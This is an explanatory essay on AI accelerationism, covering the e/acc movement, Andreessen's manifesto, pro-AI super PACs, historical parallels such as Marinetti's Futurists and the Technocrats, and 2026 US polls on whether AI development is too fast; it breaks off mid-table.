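# Do voters support faster AI development? Accelerationist politics in polls and elections

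## What accelerationists ask for and what they assume about voters

AI accelerationism is the view that companies and governments should speed up the development of artificial intelligence. Its supporters, many of them technology founders, investors and engineers in the United States, want stronger AI systems as soon as possible and few legal limits on the people who build them. They also want a lot of construction, because large AI models run on specialized chips in data centers, which use enormous amounts of electricity.

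The word "accelerationism" has other uses. An older left-wing version looked to technology for a way out of capitalism. Jacob Metcalf's *Trump 2.0 Runs on Tech Accelerationism* (2025) describes every kind of accelerationism, including the AI version, as a strategy for hastening the collapse of existing institutions. *The paradox of AI accelerationism and the promise of public interest AI* (2025), an editorial in the journal *Science*, defines it more neutrally as the idea that AI development should be "accelerated without restraint to drive radical societal change". Even that is too strong for some people who use the label. Vitalik Buterin, who created the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, argues for "d/acc", a more careful acceleration that tries to avoid concentrated power and loss of control. He debated a founder of the faster school in *Vitalik Buterin vs Beff Jezos*, on the a16z crypto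 show.

Accelerationists who ask for "few legal limits" usually still accept some laws. Ben Horowitz (2023) wrote in *Politics and the Future* that AI should have to operate within the law, but that governments should not regulate "math, FLOPs, methods of R&D". (A FLOP is one arithmetic operation. Lawmakers have used the number of FLOPs that go into training a model to decide which models a rule covers.) On this view, fraud committed with AI is still illegal, but the state should not supervise how anyone trains a model.

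### From a Twitter label to a Washington program

The present form of the idea began on Twitter in May 2022, when a pseudonymous user, Beff Jezos, posted a message introducing "effective accelerationism", or e/acc. *Tech Strikes Back*, Nadia Asparouhova's article in The New Atlantis, describes the name as a jab at effective altruism and says Jezos admits the announcement was partly a joke. Effective altruism is a philanthropic movement that tries to do as much good as possible, and its donors have put large sums into research on AI's dangers. Forbes revealed in December 2023 that Jezos was Guillaume Verdon, a physicist and former Google engineer.

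In July 2022, Beff Jezos and bayeslord published a statement of principles, *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*. They argue from physics that matter tends to arrange itself into forms that capture more usable energy. Living things are one such form, and intelligence is another, since it helps an organism find resources. Companies and states do the same on a larger scale, and capitalism moves resources toward whichever of them prove useful, so they see capitalism as a kind of intelligence that learns by trying many things at once. In their view, regulators work from a crude model of a process too complex to predict, and their rules reduce the number of things anyone tries. They conclude that the market should be left to find uses for a new technology, which Jezos describes as following the "will of the universe". One reader objected in a comment that a doctor could say the same of a cancer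 patient's death, which also returns useful nutrients to the ecosystem. The objection is fair, because the existence of a natural tendency is not in itself a reason to promote it.

This argument doesn't involve voters. The founders were talking to engineers, and largely about engineers' morale. Asparouhova quotes Verdon as saying of e/acc's origins, "Let's make an ideology where the engineers and builders are heroes." She found no legislative agenda in e/acc, and its followers split about evenly between left and right in an informal Twitter poll.

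Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, gave the idea money and a wider audience. In early 2023 he joined the founders for a public audio conversation, available as a rough transcript, diyhpl.us' *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca* (2023). He said that most accelerationists of left and right want to speed things up in order to break them, whereas he wanted growth. He argued that fifty years of stagnation had turned politics into a zero-sum fight, and that the remedy was to "slam the throttle forward as hard as possible". He asked whether that was e/acc, and Verdon said it was.

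That October Andreessen (2023) set out accelerationist beliefs in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, which defines accelerationism as "the conscious and deliberate propulsion of technological development". Jones (2023), in *Marc Andreessen just dropped a 'Techno-Optimist Manifesto'*, put its length at 5,200 words, much of it in one-line declarations of belief. Andreessen writes that any slowing of AI will cost lives, and that preventing an AI that would have saved people is "a form of murder". He wants the rest of the world to reach his own society's level of energy use, and then everyone's use to increase a thousandfold. He regrets that the United States never built the 1,000 nuclear plants that President Nixon called for in 1973. He names "trust and safety", "tech ethics" and "risk management" among the ideas he considers hostile, and puts Beff Jezos and bayeslord at the top of his list of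 "patron saints".

Andreessen called all this "a material philosophy, not a political philosophy". Two months later, in December 2023, Horowitz announced that their firm would back political candidates for the first time, as "non-partisan, one issue voters" whose issue was technology. In July 2024, *The Little Tech Agenda* (Andreessen and Horowitz, 2024) named bad government policy as the greatest threat to startups, and both men came out in support of Donald Trump the same month. SiliconANGLE (2024) reported that Horowitz expected some friends to be angry and said his reasons concerned only technology.

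Trump won and made the technology investor David Sacks his "czar" for AI and cryptocurrency. In August 2025 Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and other investors launched Leading the Future, a $100 million network of super PACs that Fortune (2025) expected to follow Sacks' line on regulation. SiliconANGLE's *Silicon Valley AI leaders launch $100M Leading the Future super-PAC* (2025) explains that super PACs are US political committees that may raise and spend unlimited money for or against candidates, but may not give money to them or coordinate with their campaigns. In a little over three years, accelerationism had gone from a joke among anonymous accounts to a movement with allies in the White House and a campaign fund, without needing to persuade the general public of anything about AI.

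### Four beliefs about the public

Accelerationists have written far more about thermodynamics and markets than about voters. Their views on public support have to be pieced together from manifestos, interviews and asides, and they come to roughly four beliefs:

1. Most people favor progress, or will once somebody makes the case to them.
2. Support will follow when the benefits arrive, so there is no need to win it first.
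3. Voters care little about AI, so organized money can decide policy.
4. Markets and rivalry with China will settle the pace, whatever voters think.

Few people hold all four views, and it would be hard to do so consistently. Someone who expects persuasion to work has a reason to campaign, but not if they also think the pace of AI development is already settled.

Of the accelerationists, Andreessen most clearly believes that the public can be persuaded. He writes in the manifesto that people who fear technology are captives of bad ideas after a six-decade "mass demoralization campaign", and that techno-optimists will explain to them that "their fears are unwarranted and the future is bright". He assumes that people were taught this fear and can be taught out of it. The e/acc founders were more optimistic. Bayeslord said in the 2023 conversation that the label spread because it named "latent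 beliefs" that many people already had, though he was presumably thinking of Twitter users interested in technology. Joe Lonsdale, an investor who later helped to fund Leading the Future, blames the public's gloom on the dystopian turn in science fiction and calls e/acc the antidote.

Sacks took the same belief into government. *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) reported his argument in November 2025 that Americans' distrust of AI was manufactured. He cited researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt's figure of more than $1 billion that donors close to effective altruism had spent on AI's dangers. He also cited polling in which 83% of Chinese respondents thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, compared with 39% of Americans.

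The gap between China and the United States is large, but it is weak evidence about the cause because the countries differ in many ways besides the budgets of AI safety charities. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, made a stronger objection in Roytburg's article when he replied that the donors worry about human extinction, while most people fear cheating, bias and lost jobs. A successful propaganda campaign would presumably have left the public repeating its message. Andreessen himself once told the e/acc founders that the human brain has a fear circuit that fires constantly and that "there's no optimism circuit" to counter it, which is a reason to doubt that explanation alone would be enough.

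A speaker in the same conversation, identified only as "anton", expected public support to follow benefits and blamed technologists for much of the public's doubt. He said software had helped people to coordinate but had added little to human power over nature in thirty years, and that technologists would have to "produce material progress in people's lives" before anyone believed in progress. He therefore treated the public's doubts as reasonable until the industry delivered something. Andreessen's manifesto gives an economic reason to expect such benefits, citing the economist William Nordhaus' estimate that the creators of a technology capture about 2% of its value and the other 98% goes to society.

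Anton did not say that the industry could skip persuasion in the meantime. The best source for that half of the belief is a 2010 speech by Peter Thiel, the investor and Republican donor, which Metcalf quotes. Thiel said technology might let a person change the world "without having to constantly convince people" who will never agree, and he called it an "incredible alternative to politics". He was speaking about technology in general, twelve years before e/acc, and he did not promise that the unconvinced would come round later. Metcalf takes the passage as evidence of contempt for democracy. The e/acc founders would answer that they are the ones resisting control from above. Verdon, by contrast, wanted to change the culture first, because he thought a pessimistic culture would never let the technology get built.

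Money might decide AI policy, even against majority opinion, if the issue has low salience. Opinion is the side a voter takes on an issue, and salience is how much the issue affects that voter's choice of candidate. Suppose 700 of a district's 1,000 voters want stricter rules for AI, but only 10 would change their vote over it. A candidate who opposes the rules risks losing those 10 votes. If an industry group then pays for advertisements about rent and crime that bring in 50 votes, the candidate gains by siding with the industry. If 200 of the 700 would change their vote over AI, the candidate could lose more votes than the advertisements bring in, even though opinion hasn't changed.

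Anton Leicht, who writes about the politics of AI, applied this reasoning to the super PACs. The model for Leading the Future was Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, which frightened many candidates by spending heavily against a few it considered hostile. Leicht wrote in *A Preemption Deal Worth Making* that Fairshake's approach worked "because nobody really cares about crypto", so politicians had nothing to gain from fighting it. He expected money to lose much of this power on issues voters do care about, such as children's safety and jobs.

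The accelerationists' own statements support only part of the third belief. Horowitz promised that "every penny" his firm donated would go to like-minded candidates or against hostile ones, so he plainly thinks the money matters, but he makes no claim about how much voters care. That premise is Leicht's reading of the strategy, and no accelerationist seems to have stated it in public. It may also be out of date. Voters were already growing more worried about energy bills and jobs by the time Andreessen, Horowitz, Brockman and others had put $50 million into the super PAC, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Kingpins Adopt Crypto's Playbook in Bid to Get Allies Elected* (2026). Still, although many voters had opinions on AI by July, it was much less clear how many would vote on them. Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) found that month that candidates were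 not yet clearly winning or losing on AI alone.

The fatalist belief that voters cannot control the pace of AI development goes back to the *Notes* of 2022, where Jezos argues that accurate control of such a complex system is "practically impossible". In the conversation with Andreessen, a speaker named Amjad called AI "inherently uncontrollable". Someone had just leaked the weights of Meta's LLaMA model (the numbers that make up a trained system), and anyone could download them. Amjad thought no law could stop that.

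Rivalry with China is a second reason. Andreessen writes that technologically weak democracies "lose to their autocratic rivals". Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) reports that the leaders of Leading the Future, Zac Moffatt and Josh Vlasto, present rapid development and light regulation as crucial to the race with China. But if a country can lose that race, its politics matter. Sacks told an audience at Davos in January 2026 that American pessimism about AI was a "self-inflicted injury", as Fortune (2026) reported, which implies that public opinion has an effect. Andreessen and Horowitz both accept that politics can cripple a technology, since they believe bad politics did so to nuclear power. Putting $100 million into elections would also be hard to justify if voters could not affect AI development. Most of these people seem to hold a weaker claim than fatalism,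 which is that American voters could slow AI in America, China would carry on, and Americans would regret it. They can make that argument to voters, but it doesn't justify ignoring them.

### "Hands off" as a platform

Leicht wants accelerationists to remain a force in politics but thinks they are wasting their position. In his spring 2026 essay *Failing the Future*, he argues that their central request has always been for government not to intervene, and that nobody can hold a coalition together with that request. His main example is the attempt to stop states from enforcing their own AI laws without a federal law to replace them. Fifteen months into a friendly administration, with Republicans also controlling Congress, accelerationists had not won that moratorium, though they faced no serious federal regulation either. Leicht calls this a draw, and a poor result given how much power they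 had.

Leicht's explanation is that allies in Congress have to defend "hands off" in public. He imagines a 2028 primary debate in which Josh Hawley, a populist Republican senator, or Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a left-wing Democratic congresswoman, calls for a pause in AI because it puts American lives and jobs at risk. A moderate opponent who has taken the industry's money then has to reply. With only "hands off" to offer, the moderate can't point to a record of dealing with the risks or explain why they are worth taking. Leicht writes that such politicians "might abandon ship if they can, or lose if they cannot". He admits that he doesn't know the right reply either, and he wants the industry to write one and test it in polls long before anybody needs it.

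Leicht sees two further problems. People who insist that no law is necessary cannot easily offer a good one, so when an accident or an alarming poll finally moves Congress to act, legislators will turn to bills that other people wrote. And without minimal rules, the least careful companies will cause more of the incidents that turn the public against AI. Leicht also disagrees with the idea that support will follow benefits. He argues that AI's harms are visible and easy to exploit, while its benefits are hard to trace back to it. For example, a patient who got a drug sooner because of AI may never learn that AI was involved. He therefore expects AI to become less popular as it becomes more capable.

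He proposed that the industry accept broader regulation, including help for workers and some outside oversight of AI companies, and spend its money on building up moderates instead of attacking opponents. He took some hope from an OpenAI policy blueprint that proposed large institutional changes to prepare society for rapid progress, though he acknowledged that it might be only for show. He thought that even if all this succeeded, a moderate pro-technology position would never win as many votes as an anti-AI one, and he hoped only that it would be strong enough to survive.

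Leicht made this forecast before the 2026 midterms and without polling of his own. An accelerationist could reasonably reply that if AI will transform the economy within a few years, holding off regulation until 2028 may be most of what the movement needs, and a later collapse of its political position would come too late to matter much. That reply depends heavily on the technology arriving on time and on the public liking it when it does.

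Part of Leicht's advice is to find a "better story" about what advanced AI would do for the average voter. Such a story differs from a speed-focused demand, which asks for faster or larger AI development as such and names no benefit for the voter. Suppose one candidate for county office promises to help America build AI faster than any other country, while her rival promises that a new data center will cut every household's property tax by $400 a year. If the rival wins, the result shows that voters like lower taxes, and they might have voted the same way for a car factory that brought the same tax cut. Some of his supporters may even want AI to slow down. A win for the first candidate would be better evidence that voters want faster AI development, though still weak evidence if they had simply disliked her opponent.

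In their campaign work, accelerationists mostly talk like the second candidate. When Leading the Future endorsed three Democrats in May 2026, Vlasto said that its candidates would pass a national framework that "creates jobs for American workers, wins the race against China" and keeps children and other users safe, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). He did not explicitly call for faster AI development. Perhaps the group had concluded that calling for speed does not win votes, or perhaps its leaders see jobs and victory over China as the purpose of speed. The line about China falls somewhere between the two kinds of appeal. It gives a reason for speed, but the reason is the nation's standing, and voters have to work out how they would benefit.

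## Earlier movements that sought votes for speed and technology

Marc Andreessen's "patron saints" include Filippo Tommaso Marinetti, an Italian poet who celebrated racing cars and founded a political party in 1918. Marinetti was trying to turn enthusiasm for technology into a mass movement, and others tried after him. In the United States, the Technocrats of 1932 and 1933 wanted engineers to run the economy. In Britain, the left accelerationists of the 2010s hoped to win majorities for automating as much work as possible. These movements belong to different countries and eras, and only Marinetti stood for election, so they can suggest hypotheses about the politics of AI but cannot prove them.

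### Marinetti and the Milan election of 1919

Futurism began as an art movement. In *The Futurist Manifesto* (1909), Marinetti praised "the beauty of speed", and over the next few years he made speed into something like a religion. MacNett's *The Fascist-Futurist Challenge to Liberal Modernity* describes a 1916 manifesto in which Marinetti imagined the Danube running in a straight line at 300 kilometers per hour.

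Two years later, on 11 February, L'Italia Futurista (1918) printed the program of Marinetti's Futurist Political Party. Speed is not among its sixteen points, though the word does appear among the slogans in the masthead, next to sport and machinery. Marinetti promised a maximum eight-hour working day, equal pay for women, votes for women, workers' pensions and land for war veterans. He wanted the state to seize half of all fortunes made from war contracts. He also wanted easy divorce, the expulsion of the clergy from Italy and the total defeat of Austria-Hungary.

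A few of the points do concern technology. Marinetti wanted new roads and railways, technical instruction in workshops, and industry in the "dead cities" that lived off their past. He proposed to fill parliament with industrialists, engineers, farmers and merchants. If that didn't work, he would abolish parliament and have the public elect a government of 20 technicians, with an assembly of 20 people under thirty to spur them on. These proposals would have modernized Italy, but he also gave voters many other reasons to support them.

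Marinetti seems to have kept speed out of the program on purpose, apparently because he had concluded that his enthusiasm for it would not win a majority. He ends the program by separating the party from the art movement, which he says is always ahead of the people's slow sensibility and which the majority often misunderstands and opposes. The party was supposed to grasp the needs of the present, and anyone could join it, even people with no feeling for art.

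In March 1919 the Futurists joined the Fasci di Combattimento, Benito Mussolini's new movement, which adopted several of their demands. In the parliamentary election of 16 November, Marinetti ran on the Fascist list in Milan with Mussolini and the conductor Arturo Toscanini. Circolo Rosselli Milano's *Pellizza da Volpedo, Turati, i ferrovieri e il suicidio della sinistra* gives the list 4,657 votes. The Socialists won 170,201, or 53.88%, which implies that the Fascist list got about 1.5%. Milan's Socialists celebrated with a mock funeral for Mussolini.

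Nobody can tell how many of those 4,657 people were voting for Marinetti, and most of the city had stronger reasons to vote for someone else, most obviously the war. *The Rise of Mass Parties, Liberal Italy, and the Fascist Dawn (1919–1924)* (Adinolfi, 2025) quotes the newspaper La Stampa, which called the national result a "resounding condemnation of the war". The Socialists, who had opposed Italy's entry most firmly, tripled their seats from 52 to 156. Marinetti had called war the "sole hygiene of the world", and the Futurists had campaigned hard for Italy to join.

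Marinetti's campaign call to expel the papacy can't have helped either, in a city where the new Catholic party took 23% of the vote. Workers who wanted an eight-hour day could already vote for the Socialists, who had trade unions, cooperatives and town councils behind them. The Fasci, according to Adinolfi, had greatly exaggerated their membership in claiming 40,000 and couldn't settle on a strategy for alliances.

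Still, the printed program may hardly have mattered. Marinetti had spent ten years making himself notorious, and voters may have rejected him as the man who wanted to burn the libraries and flood the museums, whatever he was now promising about pensions. If so, Milan's voters were partly rejecting speed. The result fits this explanation as well as the others, because many things about the list were unpopular at once.

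The historian Selena Daly writes in The Conversation's *How the Italian Futurists shaped the aesthetics of modernity* that Marinetti felt his message wasn't getting through, so he disbanded the party and gave up parliamentary politics. Mussolini later used the Futurists' vocabulary as rhetoric. In a January 1923 speech at the headquarters of a motor transport company, quoted by MacNett, he promised that his "government of speed" would clear away whatever was stagnant in Italian life. He was already prime minister by then and had not needed to win an election on speed.

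### Technocracy in the Depression

Howard Scott, the leader of the American Technocrats, had less patience with elections than Marinetti did. In 1931 and 1932, a group of engineers and scientists in New York surveyed energy use and economic growth in North America, and Scott's movement grew out of that survey. Watkins, an economist at San José State University, writes that Scott joined the group and soon became its spokesman.

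Scott's argument started from unemployment. If a new machine lets 10 workers make what 100 made before, the factory can produce as much as ever, but the other 90 lose their wages and can't buy what it makes. Scott blamed prices and businessmen, and thought engineers could do better by running production according to the energy available. He wanted to replace money with certificates based on that energy, which every citizen would receive and have to spend. The 90 could then buy the goods, and nobody would have a reason to hold the machine back.

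The Technocrats therefore promised abundance in the worst years of the Depression. Baker's *The Engineered Society* describes their belief that rational management by engineers would bring "ever-more prodigious levels of productivity". A rival group that had split from Scott was still making the same promise in August 1934. It wrote in a bulletin, quoted in IEET's *1930s Post-Scarcity Dreams*, of proving to people that material scarcity "would be over as soon as they willed it". This is closer to a demand for faster technology than anything in Marinetti's program, since the Technocrats wanted machines to produce as much as possible. But they wanted this for the sake of everyone's share, and they cared at least as much about who controlled the machines.

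A 1985 history quoted by oook.info dates the craze from 16 June 1932, when the New York Times first reported on the Technocrats, to 13 January 1933, when Scott tried to answer his critics on national radio in a rambling, confusing speech. The size of the membership is less certain. novum's *Welcome to the Technocracy* says that by 1933 the organization "boasted hundreds of thousands of members", but this is a claim rather than a count. Newspaper attention is better documented, but it isn't the same as support.

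None of this attention turned into votes, because the Technocrats ran no candidates. Scott had called politics a "scourge" in the title of a 1920 article. He wanted engineers to replace politicians and businesspeople, and hoped to abolish the offices he could have run for. He also had no real plan for getting from the existing government to the one he wanted. Akin (1977), in *Technocracy and the American dream*, attributes the movement's quick decline to its leaders' failure to reconcile their "technological aristocracy" with democracy.

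There are simpler explanations for the decline. Baker points out that Scott, who wanted engineers in charge, had "decidedly shaky credentials as an engineer". Temple (1944), writing in the Marxist journal New International, thought the New Deal had drawn attention away from the Technocrats. The dates are consistent with both playing a part. Franklin Roosevelt took office in March 1933, seven weeks after the radio speech, so his program can't have started the decline, but it could well have prevented a recovery. People who had looked to Scott for a way out of the Depression now had a government offering jobs and relief. Akin's explanation doesn't account for the timing, since the Technocrats were just as undemocratic in December 1932, when public interest in them was high. But it helps explain why that interest produced so little lasting organization.

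Other movements of the 1930s made more specific promises and lasted longer. Francis Townsend, a California doctor, proposed an old-age pension in September 1933, and by 1936 his organization claimed about two million members. His campaign helped push Congress toward Social Security, though its network of local clubs may deserve some of the credit along with the popular demand for a pension. The Utopian Society of America, which drew on Technocracy and promised abundance, claimed 500,000 members in 1934, mostly in Los Angeles, but lost them the next year in a quarrel over money and undemocratic leadership.

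In 1938 a Belgian Technocrat Party unexpectedly won 21,000 votes and six seats on Antwerp's city council. It got 0.6% of the national vote the following year and never ran again. The name evidently didn't scare off voters in Antwerp, but one success in a city election isn't enough to show that they wanted engineers in power.

The American movement may still have had some influence. Warren concludes in *Technocracy Movement* that it stimulated debate about machines and inequality, and "probably" helped make Americans more open to federal involvement in the economy. If so, Scott's ideas had most of their effect through politicians who did not intend to let engineers run the country.

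### Left accelerationism and the shorter working week

Left accelerationists also wanted technological progress, but they understood that they would have to build a majority. According to Cunningham's *A Marxist Heresy*, the critic Benjamin Noys used the word "accelerationism" in a 2010 book to describe a tendency he disliked, and Alex Williams and Nick Srnicek then adopted it for their own program. They set out that program in the *#ACCELERATE MANIFESTO for an Accelerationist Politics* (2013), on the website Critical Legal Thinking.

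Williams and Srnicek said they did not want speed for its own sake. They accused Nick Land, a philosopher who expected capitalism to produce a technological singularity, of confusing speed with acceleration. They argued that capitalism moves fast but always in the same direction, producing a stream of slightly better gadgets. By acceleration they meant a "navigational" process in which society can choose where its technology goes. They thought capitalism was holding technology back through patent wars and narrow aims, and that a different economy could release it. Accelerationists in the AI debate usually blame the state for holding technology back.

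The manifesto's most popular idea is probably that "All of us want to work less." Williams and Srnicek recall that the economist John Maynard Keynes predicted in 1930 that people would one day work three hours a day. Machines had improved enormously since then, yet work had spread into the rest of life. They concluded that people would not benefit from technology automatically, and called it necessary but "never sufficient without socio-political action".

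They were much vaguer about elections. Their three medium-term goals were a network of institutions to develop new ideas, reform of the media, and a rebuilding of working-class power. They modeled the first on the Mont Pelerin Society, the group of free-market intellectuals who prepared the ground for the policies of the 1980s. They did not propose a party. They wrote that democracy can be defined only by its goal of "collective self-mastery", not by voting or discussion, and that secrecy and hierarchy have a place in politics.

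Srnicek and Williams offered the majority more in their 2015 book, *Inventing the Future*, which called for full automation, a shorter working week, a basic income (a regular payment to everyone, with no conditions) and an end to the belief that people must earn their living through work. They intended these demands to support one another. In the factory where 10 workers now do the job of 100, automation alone leaves 90 people unemployed and with good reason to vote against it. A basic income gives them something to live on, and a shorter week shares out the remaining work. A basic income also speeds up automation, because people who receive it can turn down bad jobs, so employers have to raise wages or buy machines.

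That program includes faster automation, which makes it the closest of the historical cases to a speed-focused demand. But it also offers a basic income and a shorter working week, which voters can understand without caring about technology. A government could provide both without speeding up automation.

Parts of the package have reached the ballot, but no major party seems to have campaigned on full automation itself. In June 2016 Swiss voters rejected an unconditional basic income, with about 77% against. That was a fairly direct vote on basic income, including its cost, but not on the pace of automation. In 2019 Britain's Labour Party promised to cut the average full-time week to 32 hours within ten years with no loss of pay, funded by higher productivity. It also proposed to test a basic income. Labour lost badly, but the election was dominated by Brexit and by doubts about its leader,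 Jeremy Corbyn, so the defeat is very weak evidence of how voters felt about working less.

Left accelerationism found a more enthusiastic audience among artists and theorists, though this kind of influence doesn't bring in many votes. In *Speed Trials* (2015), a conversation with Srnicek and Williams, the curator Mohammad Salemy calls the manifesto "an important turning point" in his research for an exhibition and a conference.

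Noys (2025), in *The Corpse of Accelerationism*, argues that accelerationism has exhausted itself, like Futurism and other avant-gardes before it. He says its members were right to question the left's fear of technology, but they mostly replaced that fear with love, which is "largely just an inversion", and so never thought critically enough about what technology is and who controls it. He sees the same fault in the Futurists, who turned technology "from a social reality into a mythic force". He adds that right-wing accelerationism has proved more durable and has resurfaced in the corporate world as e/acc.

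The criticism seems a little harsh on the manifesto, which called for planning and collective control. It applies better to the manifesto's tone, with phrases such as "Promethean politics" and "maximal mastery". The manifesto also gave few details about which institutions would do the controlling, or how a voter could remove the people in charge. Noys is explaining why an intellectual movement faded, and he offers no evidence about voters. He concedes that one could call it "a very restricted movement, unknown by much of humanity", and that obscurity probably explains its absence from ballots better than any flaw in its philosophy.

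## Polls on whether AI development should go faster or slower

American pollsters have asked about the speed of AI development many times. In 2026, four organizations asked national samples whether it was "too fast", "about right" or "too slow", or used similar wording. In every poll, at least eight times as many people chose "too fast" as "too slow".

Different wording is unlikely to reverse a lead that large, but it does change how many people appear to want faster AI, from about 1% in one poll to 25% in another. Campaigners on either side can find a number they like, so the exact question each pollster asked matters.

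### Is AI moving too fast?

In the newest poll, the Associated Press and NORC, a research organization at the University of Chicago, surveyed 2,140 adults from September 24 to 28. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% thought AI in the United States was developing too quickly. At the time, some leaders of AI companies were calling for a slowdown and President Trump was arguing against one (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). Many respondents had probably heard both views.

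Three other pollsters had asked similar questions earlier in the year. Fox News (2026) asked registered voters in January about the use of AI rather than its development. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives the exact percentages. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a February survey by the Pew Research Center. YouGov (2026) asked twice in May and early June for The Economist.

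| Poll, 2026 | Sample | Too fast | About right | Too slow | Rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News, January 23–26 | 1,005 registered voters | 59% | 33% | 6% | 2% |
| Gottfried and colleagues (Pew), February 17–23 | 5,119 adults | 63% | 19% | 2% | 16% |
| YouGov, May 9–11 | 1,549 adult citizens | 71% | 27% | 2% | 0% |
| YouGov, May 29–June 1 | 1,604 adult citizens | 65% | 22% | 1% | 12% |
| Labow (AP-NORC), September 24–28 | 2,140 adults | 64% | 27% | 8% | 1% |

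The two YouGov polls show no sign that Americans became less worried about the pace of AI development in May, although the share answering "too fast" fell from 71% to 65% in three weeks. The share answering "about right" also fell, from 27% to 22%. The three answers add up to 100% in the early May poll but only 88% in the one at the end of the month, presumably because YouGov offered a "not sure" option the second time. Among the 88% who gave an opinion in the second poll, 74% chose "too fast", 25% "about right" and 1% "too slow". The difference between 71% and 74% is smaller than the 3.5-point margin of error YouGov reports.

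The same calculation raises Pew's 63% to 75%. It assumes that the unsure would divide like everyone else if pressed, which may be wrong, since people who decline to answer may care less. Independents seem to be the least decided. The share of them saying "too fast" fell by ten points between the YouGov polls, compared with six among Democrats and two among Republicans. In the later poll, about a fifth of independents chose neither "too quickly" nor "the right pace".

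The "too slow" column is the closest thing in these polls to a count of accelerationists. The difference between 2% in February and 8% in September is not good evidence of growth, because Fox already had 6% in January. Fox and AP-NORC both asked about AI in the United States, while Pew and YouGov seem to have asked about AI in general. Naming the country may have reminded a few people of the race with China, but that is a guess, and differences between the samples could explain as much. Even 8% of American adults would be about 21 million people, which is enough for a movement but far short of a majority.

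Accelerationists could reasonably claim some of the "about right" group too. American AI companies have been working under few federal limits, so people content with the present pace accept much of what accelerationists already have. Generously counting this group as supporters gives accelerationists 35% of AP-NORC's sample and 39% of Fox's. But people who are content with the pace aren't necessarily enthusiastic about AI. Ortutay and Sanders interviewed Kelly Opp, a 62-year-old Republican in Albuquerque, who said "the speed doesn't really bother me" but also thought people would overuse AI and that it could make them lazy.

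Some poll questions about the pace of AI don't measure whether people approve of it. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a March survey of 1,397 adults, in which 51% said AI was moving faster than they had expected, 38% about as fast and 8% not as fast. Respondents could answer "faster" whether they welcomed the pace or feared it.

### From "too fast" to "slow down"

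People who say AI is developing too fast may still oppose a policy to slow it down, perhaps because they distrust the government that would have to carry it out or think nobody can. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver, told Ortutay and Sanders that he could picture self-driving trucks running on the interstate day and night. He didn't ask for a law against them. He said of AI, "It's going to evolve," and that there was nothing he could do to control it.

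The share of people who support slowing AI is close to the share who say it is moving too fast. In August 2023 YouGov polled Americans for the AI Policy Institute, an organization that favors tighter control of AI. DailyAI's *The public would prefer slower AI development, poll reveals* (2023) reported that a majority favored slowing down, and Public Citizen's *Years of Polling Shows Overwhelming Voter Support for a Crackdown on AI* (2026) gives the figure as 72% of voters. The same document lists a March 2026 Ipsos survey in which 66% agreed that AI development needs to slow down.

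Ipsos also found that 76% agreed people need to keep up with AI's advancement. Because 66% and 76% add up to 142%, at least 42% agreed with both statements if the same people answered both questions. The two views are compatible. A bookkeeper may want accounting software to improve more slowly and still take a course in it because she expects it to improve anyway. But people also tend to agree with statements that pollsters read to them, so 66% may be a little high.

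Support for a complete pause is about as large, at least when the pollster attaches a condition to it. For *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* (2025), Verasight surveyed 1,509 adults between July 30 and August 4, 2025. It asked about a temporary pause on systems that can outperform humans at most tasks, "until stronger regulations are in place". 67% were in favor, though only 36% strongly, while 16% were against and 17% were not sure. Verasight introduced the idea as a proposal from "some experts" and didn't mention any who opposed it. Respondents who mainly wanted the regulations could also have said yes without caring much about the pause.

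The Future of Life Institute (2025) found a similar figure that October, with 64% supporting an immediate pause on advanced AI until developers prove it safe. The safety condition seems to affect support. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) summarizes a September poll as showing that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it.

Accelerationists can fairly object that many of these polls come from groups that had no reason to publish a poll in which Americans wanted faster AI. The Future of Life Institute organized the 2023 open letter calling for AI laboratories to pause. The AI Policy Institute wants more regulation, and Public Citizen, a consumer group, campaigns against large technology companies.

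Pollsters without that motive get similar results. Fox News, Pew and AP-NORC all found majorities saying "too fast". Gallup's partner for its main poll on the subject had the opposite stake. It was the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank that former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt founded to help the United States stay ahead in technology. That poll still found 80% in favor of keeping safety rules even if they slow AI down.

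A September 2026 poll of 1,502 registered voters produced one of the lowest "too fast" figures, although its sponsor had an obvious interest in a high one. The sponsor was a new organization launched by Alex Bores, who had become a leading target of the AI industry during his unsuccessful run for Congress in New York. About half of respondents said AI was moving too fast, according to *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026), well below the 64% in AP-NORC's poll the same month.

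Sponsors seem to influence how polls are summarized more than the percentages themselves. Public Citizen begins its list of polls by saying that voters "overwhelmingly oppose AI's development and deployment". But most of the polls it lists are about rules, trust and a slower pace, and a person can want all three and still want AI.

### When speed has a price

In a trade-off question, respondents must choose between two goods, such as speed and safety. This is closer to the decision a legislator faces, since few laws slow AI down for its own sake. But the pollster has to decide what respondents would gain and give up with each choice, and those decisions affect the answers.

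*Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, by Vigers and Lall, reports a 2025 Gallup poll that asked whether to keep rules for safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, or to develop it "as quickly as possible" even if that meant fewer rules. Axios' *Americans to business* (2025) covers a Harris poll from May 2025 that asked respondents to choose between getting AI right the first time and making breakthroughs faster. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports a December 2025 Fox News poll that asked 1,001 registered voters to choose between careful and rapid development. *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026) covers a May 2026 Fox News poll that asked another 1,002 whether regulation should put the public's interests or innovation first. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They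 Don't Want It in Charge* (2026) reports an August survey about strict and minimal regulation.

| Poll | The careful option | Share | The faster or freer option | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Axios (Harris), May 2025 | Slowly and right the first time, even if that delays breakthroughs | 77% | Quickly, to speed breakthroughs, even with mistakes | 23% |
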